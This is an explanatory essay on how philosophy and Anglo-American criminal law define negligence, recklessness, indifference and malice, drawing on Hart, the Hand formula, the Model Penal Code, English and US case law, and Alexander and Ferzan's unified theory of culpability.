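# Recklessness, indifference and malice: how an agent can fail to be responsible, and how each could be defined for a computational agent

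## What it means for an agent to lack responsibility

Moral philosophers and criminal lawyers distinguish recklessness, indifference and malice as faults in agents who harm or endanger other people. A reckless agent knowingly runs an unjustified risk of harming others. An indifferent agent gives harm to others little or no weight, and a malicious agent wants it for its own sake. Negligence and irresponsibility are related faults. A negligent agent creates an unjustified risk without noticing it, when a reasonable person would have noticed. An irresponsible agent fails more broadly to take seriously what its position requires, such as finding out about risks, taking care and answering for results.

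A death on the road may count as an accident, a manslaughter or a murder, depending on what the driver knew and wanted. Writers disagree about what separates these faults. Some hold that the difference lies in the agent's knowledge and aims, while others see a single underlying fault, too little concern for other people. The dispute now also matters for computer programs that choose among actions by scoring the likely outcomes, because anyone who wants to keep such a program from being reckless has to state exactly what recklessness is.

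### Not responsible, and irresponsible

An agent can "lack responsibility" in two nearly opposite senses. An infant who pulls a lamp off a table, or a thermostat that fails on a freezing night, lacks responsibility in the sense that nobody can sensibly hold it to a standard of conduct. Saying that a drunk driver lacks responsibility accuses the driver of failing to meet such a standard, and the accusation makes sense only because the driver could have met it.

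The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several uses of the word "responsibility" with a story about a sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for keeping everyone on the ship safe. During his final voyage, however, he drank heavily each night, and he lost the ship with all aboard. He was rumoured to be insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He held the winter storms responsible for the loss, but a criminal court convicted him and a civil court held him liable for the loss of life and property. Hart adds that he is morally responsible for the deaths.

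Hart found four senses of the word in this story. Role-responsibility covers the duties that come with a place or a task. Hart applied it broadly, so if two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a role-responsibility. Causal responsibility belongs to whatever brought a result about, which can be a storm as well as a person. Liability-responsibility is being open to punishment, claims for compensation or moral blame. Capacity-responsibility is what the doctors vouched for. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces this last idea back to Aristotle and divides it into the ability to grasp the considerations that bear on an action and the ability to direct one's own behaviour.

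An infant or a thermostat can have causal responsibility, but not moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, normal adults have the capacities that moral responsibility requires, while very young children and non-human animals are generally thought to lack them. *A Social Practice Account of Responsible Persons* (Calhoun, 2024) describes being a responsible person as a status that toddlers and cats do not have. People ordinarily presume that others have this status, but Calhoun points out that they look for evidence of conscientiousness because it is a character trait.

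Boxer distinguishes two opposites of "responsible". Someone without role-responsibility is non-responsible, whereas someone who falls short of the ideal of a responsible parent or teacher is irresponsible. A person must have responsibilities to be irresponsible about them, so calling the drunk driver irresponsible presupposes that the driver has responsibilities, which the infant does not.

Even an agent with that standing may be open to one kind of criticism and not another. The philosopher Gary Watson argued in 1996 that responsibility has two "faces", attributability and accountability. In Levy's summary in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an action is attributable to someone if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value, and she is accountable for it if others can fairly impose sanctions on her for it. Fairness matters only to accountability, because we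 appraise an agent when we judge her act cruel, but we do something to her when we punish her, and she can object that she had no reasonable chance of doing what was demanded of her.

Susan Wolf's story of JoJo, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how the two faces of responsibility can separate. JoJo is raised by an evil dictator, his father, and becomes the same kind of sadistic tyrant. He tortures his subjects, wants to torture them, and is happy to have that desire, so his cruelty fully expresses his values. Wolf argues that it may still be unfair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. Attributionists, including T. M. Scanlon, reject this excuse because they hold that people are responsible for acts that reflect their own judgments. On either view, a finding that someone acted from indifference or malice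 is primarily about what the act expressed, and it takes a further argument to establish whether punishment would be fair.

### Irresponsibility as a trait

Hart explains the captain's irresponsible behaviour by first defining a responsible person. In the definition that Boxer quotes, such a person has a settled disposition to treat his duties as important, to think about them and to try hard to carry them out. Responsible behaviour is what a responsible person would do in the same position.

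Vincent (2009), in *Responsibility*, makes a similar point about criticism. We may call a man irresponsible because of something he did, or because of a long history of doing such things, but we are criticising his character, and the history is only how we come to know about it. Garrath Williams, whose entry *Responsibility* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats responsibility as a virtue, says others can trust the responsible person to judge well, show initiative and deal with things when they go wrong. She holds herself responsible, so they do not need to. The irresponsible person has duties like everybody else, and others can blame her for neglecting them, but she does not take her duties seriously.

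Vincent and Williams disagree about how much ability the virtue requires. In earlier work that Vincent criticises, Williams held that a responsible agent must be able to weigh competing demands and judge for herself. Vincent replies with the example of Jane, who is eight, and her brother John, who is seventeen. Jane gets herself up, makes her own lunch, does her homework and looks out for John. Everyone calls her a responsible little girl, although she is too young to be fully blamed for her lapses. John has all the capacities of an adult, but he skips school, leaves his mess for others and cannot be trusted to look after his sister. On Vincent's account, Jane has the virtue without the capacity, while John has only the capacity. Williams's entry says that we do not tend to call a dutiful child responsible, because the child obeys and does not decide for himself what he ought to do. But Jane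 does much more than obey, and Vincent seems to be right about the ordinary use of the word.

John's case is less open to dispute, and Vincent argues that people like him must count as capable. If being irresponsible meant lacking the capacity for responsible conduct, irresponsible people could plead their own irresponsibility as an excuse, since lack of capacity often excuses. That would be absurd, because John's character is a reason to think worse of him. Vincent credits Heidi Maibom with an argument of this kind about psychopaths, which holds that a killer cannot be excused by pleading that he is a bad man.

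Philosophers disagree about whether an agent with no moral concern for anyone can be irresponsible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a 1967 essay in which Herbert Fingarette considers a psychopath who has no such concern and on whom no reproach has any effect. Fingarette concludes that he is not a moral agent at all, though most people would at first call him irresponsible or evil. The reasoning is that calling someone responsible or irresponsible makes sense only if holding him to account might make him act better. If that is right, a sufficiently indifferent agent cannot be accused of irresponsibility, just as an infant cannot. Maibom's argument supports the opposite view, and Williams adds that denying a person the standing of a responsible agent is an extremely serious deprivation. A person or program with no concern for others is therefore hard to classify as either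 an irresponsible agent or one to which the idea of responsibility does not apply.

Because irresponsibility is a standing trait, it can exist where nobody is in danger. Boxer counts keeping the ship's documents up to date among the captain's duties, and a captain who never does so is irresponsible even if every passenger gets home safely. Conversely, it would be odd to call a driver an irresponsible person because she took one reckless chance on the way to a funeral after thirty years of careful driving. The line between a standing trait and conduct on one occasion is not sharp. Hart says that the captain behaved irresponsibly "throughout the voyage", and people say the same of someone's behavior on a single evening, but they are then comparing the evening with how a serious person would have spent it.

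### Four failings and the idea of a justified risk

Negligence, recklessness, indifference and malice need no such history. Each describes how an agent stood towards a particular harm on a particular occasion.

A negligent agent does not notice the risk she is taking, so some writers doubt that negligence is a fault at all. A common answer is that she is responsible because she could have noticed it. Greenberg explains in *What Does It Say About Me* that both Hart and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz ground responsibility for negligence in the agent's capacities in this way. On this view, someone who could not have noticed the risk, however hard she tried, would have a good excuse.

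An agent is reckless when it knowingly takes a risk without justification. Surgeons knowingly risk their patients' lives every day without being reckless, because the expected benefit to the patient justifies the risk.

Indifference concerns the weight that the harm carries in the agent's decision. An indifferent agent need not want anybody hurt, and would be just as content if nobody were. The mark of the attitude is that certainty would make no difference: had the agent been sure that the harm would follow, the decision would have been the same. Malice gives the harm a weight of the opposite kind. The malicious agent acts because of it, and if the victim escapes, something the agent wanted has failed to happen. (Lawyers also use "malice" for states of mind that involve no wish to hurt anyone. That wider notion is legal malice, and it needs keeping apart from malice in the ordinary sense.)

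People's feelings closely follow these differences. In "Freedom and Resentment", a 1962 essay that shaped much of the modern debate, P. F. Strawson observed that people resent an injury quite differently when the person who caused it meant no harm than when that person acted out of contemptuous disregard or a malevolent wish to injure. Philosophers call what people respond to in such cases the quality of the other person's will.

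Both negligence and recklessness depend on the notion of an unjustified risk. The best-known attempt to make it exact comes from an American judge, Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge loaded with flour had broken loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sunk, while the attendant who should have been aboard had been ashore since the previous day. Was the barge's owner partly at fault for leaving it unattended? Hand proposed to compare three quantities: the burden of taking the precaution (B), the probability that harm will follow without it (P), and the size of the loss if it does (L). The owner is at fault if the burden is smaller than the probability multiplied by the loss:

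B < P × L

The product on the right is the expected harm, meaning the average harm per occasion if the same situation came up many times. An attendant's wages for a day are a small burden, a crowded wartime harbour makes an accident fairly likely, and a sunk cargo is a large loss. Hand therefore held that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

One problem with the formula is that it needs a common unit for one person's convenience and another person's injury, and treats equal amounts of the two as interchangeable, which many moral philosophers would refuse to do. It also leaves out the agent's state of mind, which a court in a criminal case must consider along with the conduct. Hand was deciding who should bear a financial loss, and his test applies to the conduct alone.

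### The Model Penal Code's four levels

A crime generally requires both a forbidden act and a particular state of mind, known as *mens rea*. American statutes once described this state of mind in inconsistent terms, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, tried to standardize in 1962 with a model statute, the *Model Penal Code*. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the aim was to persuade legislatures to replace terms such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, with four defined terms. The Code is not itself law, but England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states with culpability provisions that show its influence.

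Section 2.02 sets out the four levels, from the most to the least culpable. For the result of an action, such as a death, they come to this:

- A person acts *purposely* if it is his conscious object to cause the result.
- A person acts *knowingly* if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it.
- A person acts *recklessly* if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it will follow.
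- A person acts *negligently* if he should be aware of such a risk and is not.

Recklessness and negligence also require a "gross deviation" from a standard, given the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances known to the actor. Disregarding the risk is reckless only if it deviates grossly from how a law-abiding person would act, and failing to perceive the risk is negligent only if it deviates grossly from the care a reasonable person would take. A small miscalculation under Hand's formula might cost a defendant money in a civil court but would not make him a criminal. The drafters did not quantify "substantial" or "gross", so a jury has to judge both.

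Recklessness and negligence, the two lower levels, involve the same kind of risk, but the reckless person is aware of it and the negligent person is not. The definitions leave open why awareness should matter so much. Proof of a higher level also satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so purpose or knowledge is enough for an offence that requires only recklessness. If a statute names no level, the offence requires at least recklessness, and negligence is enough only when the legislature has said so. The test applies separately to each element of an offence, rather than to the whole act or to the person's character. A man may fire a gun on purpose, be reckless about whether anyone is behind the door, and never think about whose house it is.

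### Five drivers on one bend

In a simple example, a driver is stuck behind a slow lorry as the road enters a blind bend. Overtaking would save some time, worth 5 units. If the driver overtakes and a car is coming the other way, there will be a crash, and the harm to the people in that car will be 1,000 units on the same scale. The example ignores the danger to the driver. The real probability that a car is coming is 0.02.

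In Hand's terms, the precaution is to stay behind the lorry, and its burden is the 5 units of lost time. The expected harm of overtaking is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. Since 5 is less than 20, the driver ought to wait. Over a thousand such bends, overtaking would save 5,000 units of time but cause about twenty crashes and 20,000 units of harm. The expected harm would equal the time saved only if the chance of meeting a car fell to one in two hundred.

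In this example, five drivers overtake on a bend at the same speed and on the same line. All except the careless driver know the odds of a crash.

| Driver | State of mind | Gain | Expected harm | Level under the Model Penal Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Never thought about oncoming cars | 5 | 20 | Negligence |
| Reckless | Knew the risk and hoped the road was clear | 5 | 20 | Recklessness |
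| Indifferent | Knew the risk and would have gone even if sure of a crash | 5 | 20 | Recklessness |
| Malicious | Went in order to hit someone | 5 | 20 | Purpose |
| Ambulance driver | Knew the risk and had a dying patient aboard | 50 | 20 | None |

The levels for the first three drivers assume that a jury would find the deviation gross, which is likely for a blind bend. Hand's formula separates the ambulance driver from the others because her gain of 50 outweighs an expected harm of 20. She knowingly exposes strangers to the same danger as the reckless driver, but she has a justification. Under the formula, the other four drivers' risks are all unjustified. For the malicious driver, this result depends on not counting the pleasure of hitting someone as a gain. If it counted, a sufficiently spiteful driver would also have a justification, so any workable account of unjustified risk has to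 exclude that pleasure from the benefits.

If the ambulance had no markings and its siren were off, a film of the bend would show five vehicles crossing the centre line in the same way. Forty-nine times in fifty nothing happens, and when there is a crash, the damage is the same whoever was driving. The drivers would behave differently only if the situation changed. If the careless driver were warned about the bend, he might well stay in lane. If headlights appeared, the reckless driver would pull back, the indifferent one would carry on, and the malicious one would see the chance he was waiting for. The ambulance driver would also pull back, since a certain harm of 1,000 is far more than her 50 can justify.

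The Code's levels separate these drivers better than the film does, though not completely. None of the five acts knowingly, which would require seeing the headlights and going anyway. The malicious driver acts purposely even though he has only one chance in fifty of success, because the Code defines purpose by his conscious object and sets no minimum probability. Purpose in the Code is also broader than malice. A man who runs over his uncle for the inheritance acts purposely, because the death is his conscious object, but he would be just as pleased to get the money some other way.

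The Code has no separate level for the indifferent driver. He was aware of a risk but not practically certain of a crash, so he acted recklessly, like the driver who crossed the line hoping that the road was clear. If he had seen the headlights, he would still have gone ahead, and the Code would have placed him one level higher, even though his attitude to the people in the other car would have been the same.

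## The view that knowledge and purpose draw the lines

Defenders of the orthodox view in English and American criminal law accept this difference in treatment. The indifferent driver chooses only the risk of a crash before the headlights appear, but if he keeps going afterwards, he chooses the crash itself. They think a court should punish him for what he chose, which depends on what he foresaw and what he aimed at.

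On this view, people deserve blame for what they decide to do. Someone who aims at a death has decided on it, and so has someone who acts believing that a death is a practically certain side effect. Someone who sees only a risk of death and goes ahead has decided that his purpose is worth the risk. Someone who never noticed the risk has made no decision about it, however much damage follows.

In the blind bend example, the orthodox view judges each driver by how likely he believed a crash was (q), not by how likely it really was (p). The reckless driver knew the odds, so even by his own estimate the harm he risked outweighed the time he saved. The careless driver's q was effectively zero, so he believed he was saving time without endangering anyone. The legal philosopher Michael Moore made the same point about negligence in general, writing in 1997 that we blame negligent people despite their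 "acting rightly in the world as we see it" (quoted in Simons 2015, *Reluctant Pluralist*).

The driver's own opinion matters only on questions of fact. He cannot avoid liability by sincerely believing that a little time is worth a stranger's life, because the court decides whether the risk was justified. Crosby's *Recklessness* (2008) gives the traditional English test as whether an ordinary prudent person would have been prepared to take the risk.

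The view also has practical attractions. Anyone who knows about a danger can avoid punishment by stopping. The legal scholar D. J. Birch also observed that foresight concerns a single occasion, while proving a bad attitude may depend on past conduct that the rules of evidence usually keep from a jury.

### From wickedness to foresight

Criminal lawyers once looked for something closer to bad character. In *The Concept of Mens Rea in the Criminal Law*, Chesney quotes the American treatise writer Joel Bishop, who held that there can be no crime "without an evil mind". English judges called the state of mind that made a killing murder rather than manslaughter "malice aforethought", and they found it even in killers who had planned nothing and bore no grudge.

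In 1769 the jurist William Blackstone described a workman who throws a piece of timber into the street and kills a passer-by. Blackstone called the death an accident if it happened in a country village with few people about and the workman shouted a warning. In a busy London street, it was manslaughter even with a warning. It was murder if the workman knew that people were passing and gave no warning, because that was "malice against all mankind". This is malice in the legal sense, since the workman may not have wished anyone dead.

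Crosby, drawing on the legal theorist Alan Norrie, describes how the Criminal Law Commissioners of the Victorian period narrowed the doctrine of implied malice. The wording used by Michael Foster, an eighteenth-century lawyer, could cover killers who foresaw nothing. The Commissioners reduced the doctrine to the factual question of whether the killer had been aware of the danger. They wanted certainty, and a looser test would have left room for jurors to apply their own values.

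Judges reasoned similarly about statutes that punished people for acting "maliciously". In *R v Pembliton* (1874), a man threw a stone at people he had been fighting, missed them and broke a window. In *R v Faulkner* (1877), a sailor stealing rum from a ship's hold accidentally set the rum alight and burned the ship. The judges refused to treat an intention to do one wrong as malice about a different harm, and they quashed both convictions for the damage.

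The leading case is the Court of Criminal Appeal's *Regina v. Cunningham* (1957). Cunningham was short of money, so he went into the cellar of an empty house in Bradford, tore the gas meter from its pipes and took the eight shillings inside. He did not turn off the stop tap, which was within two feet of the meter. Gas seeped through a wall of loose rubble into the house next door and partly asphyxiated Sarah Wade, who was asleep. Cunningham admitted the theft. Prosecutors also charged him with "maliciously" causing her to take a noxious thing and so endangering her life.

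The trial judge told the jury that "malicious" meant wicked. This left the jurors little to decide, since stealing a gas meter is wicked whether or not gas escapes. The appeal judges quashed Cunningham's conviction. They held that malice in a statute means either intending the particular kind of harm that occurred, or foreseeing that it might occur and going on regardless. It requires no ill will towards the victim. The jury should have considered whether Cunningham foresaw that removing the meter might injure someone.

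The ruling separated malice from wickedness, but it also made recklessness one of the two forms of legal malice. Whether a thief acts maliciously therefore depends on whether he realises that the gas may reach his neighbour, not on whether he is fond of her or hates her.

Later judges loosened the link between the harm foreseen and the harm punished. In *R v Savage* (1991), the House of Lords held that someone who seriously injures another person acts maliciously if he foresaw some physical harm, even if minor. This is hard to defend on a strict theory of choice, because a person who foresaw only a bruise did not choose to risk a severed artery.

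### Whether a person can be reckless without noticing

When Parliament rewrote the law of criminal damage in 1971, it replaced "maliciously" with "reckless" but did not define the new word. The courts at first gave it Cunningham's meaning. Ten years later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, widened it in *R v Caldwell*. According to LawTeacher's *R v Caldwell* (2021), Caldwell had done some work for a hotel owner, quarrelled with him, got drunk and set fire to the hotel in revenge. Ten guests were inside, but someone put the fire out before it hurt any of them. Caldwell admitted damaging the building but denied being reckless about the guests' lives, saying he had been too drunk to think of them.

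Lord Diplock held that a person is reckless if his act creates an obvious risk and he either recognises some risk and goes ahead, or gives the matter no thought. As Crosby reports, Diplock considered the two states of mind equally blameworthy. He also thought it unrealistic to ask jurors to find the narrow line between realising there is a risk and not troubling to think about it.

Critics soon noticed that the test seemed to miss a third kind of person, who thinks about the risk and wrongly concludes that there is none. A driver who persuades himself that the road is clear is an example. No defendant succeeded by arguing that he was such a person. Shimmen, a martial artist who broke a shop window while showing off a kick to his friends, tried in 1987. The judges found that he thought he had removed as much of the risk as possible, and therefore knew that some remained.

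*Elliott v C* (1983) showed how harsh Diplock's rule could be. A girl of fourteen with learning difficulties poured white spirit on the floor of a shed and set it alight, destroying the shed. The magistrates acquitted her because they found that she had given no thought to the risk and would not have understood it if she had. The prosecution appealed and won, because the risk had to be obvious only to an ordinary prudent person. A year later, in *Regina v Stephen Malcolm R*, appeal judges declined to adjust the test for a boy's age, though the principle troubled them. Meanwhile, Cunningham's rule still governed malicious injury, so someone who gave no thought to an obvious risk could be guilty of damaging property but not of maliciously injuring a person.

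The House of Lords abandoned the rule in 2003, in *R v G & R*. Two boys aged 11 and 12 had lit newspapers outside a Co-op shop, thrown them under a wheelie bin and left, assuming that the fire would burn itself out. It spread to the shop and caused more than £1 million of damage. The Lords quashed the boys' convictions and held that a person is reckless if he is aware of a risk and it is unreasonable to take it in the circumstances known to him. Lord Bingham said that someone who genuinely does not perceive a risk may be stupid or unimaginative, but that neither failing should expose him to conviction for a serious crime. The definition for Australian federal offences, given in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness Issues Paper*, also requires the person to be aware of the risk, which must be substantial.

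These cases support an awareness requirement less strongly than they first appear to. The girl in the shed could not have appreciated the danger, and the boys may not have been able to. A court could have spared all three by asking whether the risk would have been obvious to *this* defendant if he or she had thought about it. Crosby and the legal scholar Dori Kimel both favour such a rule. Lord Bingham considered a milder change, comparing a child with other children of the same age, but rejected it partly because it would be anomalous to make allowances for children and none for people with mental disabilities. Kimel replies that this is a reason to make allowances for both. Even Lord Rodger, who joined the decision, called the wider kind of recklessness a legitimate policy choice that might suit some offences.

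### "Actual malice" in American libel law

The word "malice" has a similar history in the United States. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, sued the newspaper over a civil rights advertisement that contained factual errors. A jury awarded him $500,000, but the Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It held that a public official who sues over criticism of his official conduct must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Four years later, in *St. Amant v. Thompson*, the Court added that a publisher is reckless only if it in fact had serious doubts about the truth of the statement.

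Despite its name, actual malice is a form of legal malice and requires no wish to hurt anyone. A reporter who detests a senator does not act with actual malice if he sincerely believes the false story he prints about her. He would if he suspected the story was invented and printed it anyway to sell papers, even if he admired her. The test also differs from Cunningham's because it concerns the publisher's awareness of falsehood rather than of harm.

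### Why awareness might matter

The argument from choice is often an argument against punishing negligence at all. Moore and Hurd (2011), in *Punishing the Awkward, the Stupid, the Weak, and the Selfish*, examine five reasons someone could deserve blame for a risk he did not notice. He may have failed to use his ability to notice it. The failure may come from a defect in his character, or he may be to blame for acquiring or keeping that defect. He may have made poor use of the powers of reasoning that make him the person he is. Or he may have deliberately broken a rule about a known precaution.

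Moore and Hurd conclude that each explanation works for only some cases of negligence. If the careless driver was using his phone illegally, he chose to break a rule about precautions. If he was too absorbed in his own affairs to think of other drivers, the fault may lie in his character. But neither explanation covers a considerate driver whose mind wandered for a second. Moore and Hurd hold that failing to notice an unreasonable risk is never blameworthy in itself. Hurd (2016), in *The Innocence of Negligence*, extends the argument to civil claims and holds that negligence liability is a form of strict liability, meaning liability without fault.

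Moore has partly changed his position. Simons recounts that in 1990 Moore doubted whether negligence deserved any moral blame. By 1997 Moore accepted that people are somewhat blameworthy for failing to notice what they could have noticed, though far less so than deliberate wrongdoers. In his work with Hurd, he treats the boundary between negligence and recklessness as often a matter of degree.

Anyone who accepts that a person can be blameworthy for negligence, without being aware of a risk, must explain why awareness should make him more culpable and why most serious crimes should require it. Greenberg takes up this challenge in *Awareness and the Recklessness/Negligence Distinction*, in reply to the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who holds that a person can sometimes accept a risk without noticing it.

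Greenberg argues that nobody can accept a risk he has not noticed. An action's riskiness is a reason against doing it, and someone who accepts the risk responds to that reason, though in the wrong way. But nobody can respond to a reason without being aware of it. If hammering might break through a neighbour's wall, that is a reason to stop. Someone who stops because he is tired, without knowing about the danger to the wall, has not responded to that reason. Greenberg allows that a failure to notice can reveal how little someone cares. A man who tells an embarrassing story about his partner and misses her discomfort may well not care enough about her feelings. But he has not accepted her discomfort as a consequence of telling the story, because he does not know about it.

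The awareness Greenberg has in mind need not be a conscious thought. An experienced driver shifts to a lower gear before a roundabout because she knows she needs to, without saying so to herself. Similarly, a reckless driver can be aware that a car may be coming without dwelling on it. The legal theorist Kimberly Ferzan has defended a stricter view, that recklessness requires a conscious choice to take a risk.

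Greenberg then explains why awareness makes an agent more culpable. The reckless driver and the careless driver have the same reason to stay behind the lorry, but only the reckless driver knows about it. He therefore has an opportunity to act on it, and he goes ahead anyway. The careless driver may also deserve blame, because he could have gained that opportunity by paying attention. The legal scholars A. P. Simester and Findlay Stark had said that a person who chooses a risk "aligns" himself with the harm. That sounds wrong for a foreman who reluctantly keeps up unsafe practices to meet a deadline and hopes that nobody gets hurt. Greenberg's account still applies to the foreman, because he knew of the danger to his workers and could have acted on it.

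This argument applies only to people who are otherwise alike, so it does not show that the reluctant foreman is worse than a manager too callous to wonder whether his workers are safe. It is also not obvious that an extra opportunity always counts against the person who had it, because the reckless driver, unlike the careless driver, at least noticed the danger. The reckless driver seems worse because he saw a danger to other people and put his own convenience first. If so, his awareness matters at least partly because it shows his priorities.

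Greenberg bases the general rule against punishing negligence on freedom as well as culpability. A crime of negligence restricts freedom more than a crime of recklessness does, because it also exposes people to punishment for risks they may overlook. Greenberg allows exceptions to the rule when something as important as life or sexual autonomy is at stake.

### The person who avoids finding out

A rule that punishes people only for what they do knowingly gives them a reason to avoid finding out. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He had seen the compartment but claimed not to know what was in it. The appeals court upheld his conviction for knowingly importing the drug, reasoning that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge.

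Lawyers call this wilful blindness. The Supreme Court said in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, that it requires a person to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The Model Penal Code similarly treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that the fact does not exist. In libel law, the Supreme Court held in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) that purposeful avoidance of the truth can prove actual malice, though failure to investigate does not prove it alone.

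Most wilfully blind people are reckless anyway, since they suspect the truth and carry on. The doctrine of wilful blindness makes a difference when an offence requires knowledge. A smuggler whose q is 0.8 does not strictly know that he is carrying drugs, and critics object that courts are pretending he does. The usual answer is that his q would have risen to 1 if he had not deliberately avoided finding out. This answer depends on his having really suspected. Anthony Kennedy, then an appeal judge, dissented in *Jewell* partly because the trial judge had not told the jury that it must find awareness of a high probability. Without that condition, jurors could convict someone merely for failing to ask questions, which is closer to negligence.

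A factory owner who tells his staff never to show him safety reports is a harder case for the orthodox view. When a machine injures someone, he may have had no suspicion about that machine. A defender of the view can reply that he knowingly took a risk when he gave the instruction, if he realised then that it might lead to deaths. But this reply fails if he gave the instruction only because he disliked paperwork.

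The rule on drunkenness is better understood as an exception to the awareness requirement than as an application of it. Under a provision of the Model Penal Code that Lord Diplock cited in *Caldwell*, a person who misses a risk because he chose to get drunk counts as reckless if he would have noticed it when sober. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that he foresaw the danger when he started drinking. English law has a similar rule, and according to Kimel, Caldwell himself would still lose today.

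### The person who never thinks because he does not care

Simons imagines a man, Sam, who is so intent on his own pleasure that he pays no attention to whether Victoria consents to sex. Sam has not consciously disregarded any risk, so on the orthodox view he is merely negligent, like someone who makes an honest slip. Simons considers him highly culpable because he is not trying to act rightly. Simons proposes good faith as the dividing line, so a person who tries to act rightly and fails only through poor skill or judgment is not culpably indifferent.

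One reply is that people like Sam usually know more than they admit. In *R v Murphy* (1980), a case about reckless driving, Lord Justice Eveleigh said that knowledge includes what is "stored in the brain and available if called upon". Everyone knows that careless driving causes accidents, whether or not they are thinking about it at the time. But the careless driver on the bend also knows that cars come round corners, so he would count as reckless too, and almost no driver would be merely negligent. To distinguish recklessness from negligence, a court must ask whether the driver was aware of the risk he was running on that occasion, and Sam may honestly say that he was not.

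Judges sometimes avoid the difficulty by finding that the defendant must have known of the risk. Crosby describes two such cases. In *R v Parker* (1977), a man lost his temper and broke a telephone by slamming down the receiver. In *Booth v CPS* (2006), a pedestrian ran across a road to meet a friend and damaged a car. The courts held that each man had closed his mind to an obvious risk. Crosby thinks it quite possible that Parker never thought of the risk to the telephone, and suspects that the judges were really punishing both men for failing to notice a risk they should have noticed.

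Legislators can instead make negligence enough to convict someone of the gravest offences. In *DPP v Morgan* (1975), the House of Lords held that a man who honestly believed that a woman consented was not guilty of rape, even if his belief was unreasonable. Under the Sexual Offences Act 2003, the belief must be reasonable, so Sam would be guilty. Crosby objects that the Act treats a callous man and a careless one alike, without ranking the offences by moral culpability.

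Crosby prefers Mr Justice Glidewell's suggestion in *Elliott* that, when a defendant gave no thought to a risk, the court should ask why. A man who missed the risk because he was bent on revenge would be reckless, while a man who missed it because his child had just been hurt would not. Neither was aware of the danger, so the court would distinguish between them by their motives and emotions, which the orthodox view was meant to exclude.

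## The view that every case is a failure to weigh others' interests

The American legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan bring the agent's reasons back into the definition of fault but still require him to be aware of the risk. In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), written with Stephen Morse, they try to reduce every kind of criminal fault to one. On their account, a person is culpable if his reasons for acting are too weak to justify the risk he believes he is imposing on others. They call this recklessness and say that it shows insufficient concern for other people. Purpose and knowledge become extreme forms of recklessness, and negligence stops being a fault because the negligent person is unaware of the risk.

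Simons, in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, a review of the book, explains that the proposal would do away with the list of separate offences. It would also ignore results. Someone who speeds round a blind bend would deserve the same punishment whether he killed the people in an oncoming car, just missed them or met nobody, because he chose only the risk.

### From four levels to one

The reduction starts from the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. *The Essence of Culpability* (Alexander, Ferzan and Morse 2009), the chapter that sets out the argument, denies that "substantial" is a separate requirement. How large a risk someone may take depends on his reasons for taking it, so deciding whether a risk is justified already involves considering its size. In *Intoxication, Recklessness and Negligence*, the legal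 philosopher Gideon Yaffe gives the example of a driver who rolls through a stop sign at ten miles an hour, taking a tiny risk of killing a pedestrian to save only a moment.

Alexander and Ferzan then argue that an agent should be judged by the risk he believes he is imposing. In an example that Simons quotes, a man drops a bowling ball from a tall building to test gravity, believing he is seriously endangering people in the street. His companion thinks the danger is greater, the doorman would estimate it as slightly lower, and a window washer can see that the street is nearly empty. Alexander and Ferzan think it would be arbitrary to judge the man by anyone's estimate but his own. His fault therefore depends only on how likely he believes the harm to be (q) and on his reasons for going ahead.

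Knowledge is the case in which q is close to 1. A crash on the blind bend would do 1,000 units of harm, so a driver who believes the chance of a crash is one in fifty needs a reason worth at least 20 units. If he sees headlights and expects a crash, he needs a reason worth 1,000. The knowing driver is normally worse because hardly anyone has a reason that good.

Acting in order to cause harm is an extreme case of acting for a bad reason. A driver who overtakes in order to hit someone believes that he may cause harm, as the reckless driver does, but wanting to cause it is about the worst reason he could have for overtaking. He is culpable even if he is unlikely to succeed, because he has no reason that would justify even a small risk.

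Simons doubts that knowledge is only a matter of degree, and borrows an example from the legal scholar Leo Katz. A driver rushing to hospital can save five passengers by knowingly running over one pedestrian. Another driver can save one passenger by taking a 20 per cent risk of killing a pedestrian. Each can expect to save five lives for every life lost, yet knowingly killing the pedestrian seems much harder to justify. Alexander and Ferzan could reply that the reasons needed to justify a risk must strengthen faster than its probability rises. But they would then have to give up their guidance on sentencing, which multiplies each harm by its believed probability and adds up the results.

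### Why negligence drops out

On this view, someone who believes that his act carries no risk needs no reasons to justify it. The careless driver never thought about oncoming cars, so the view implies that he did nothing culpable on the bend, although he may be to blame for an earlier choice that made him inattentive. Ferzan had already admitted in an earlier article, *Holistic Culpability* (2007), that her account of culpability could not explain negligence, and she treated this as a problem for punishing negligence.

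The book supports this result with a case that most people would take as evidence against it. A socially ambitious couple leave their small child in a filling bath while they greet their dinner guests. They know the danger but believe, correctly, that they have plenty of time to get back. They become so absorbed in making a good impression that they forget the child until it is too late. Alexander and Ferzan argue that the parents did not think they were taking much of a risk when they went downstairs, and that once they had forgotten, they had no power to make themselves remember. Ingram, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Klutzy*, quotes the principle behind this argument: "culpability entails control".

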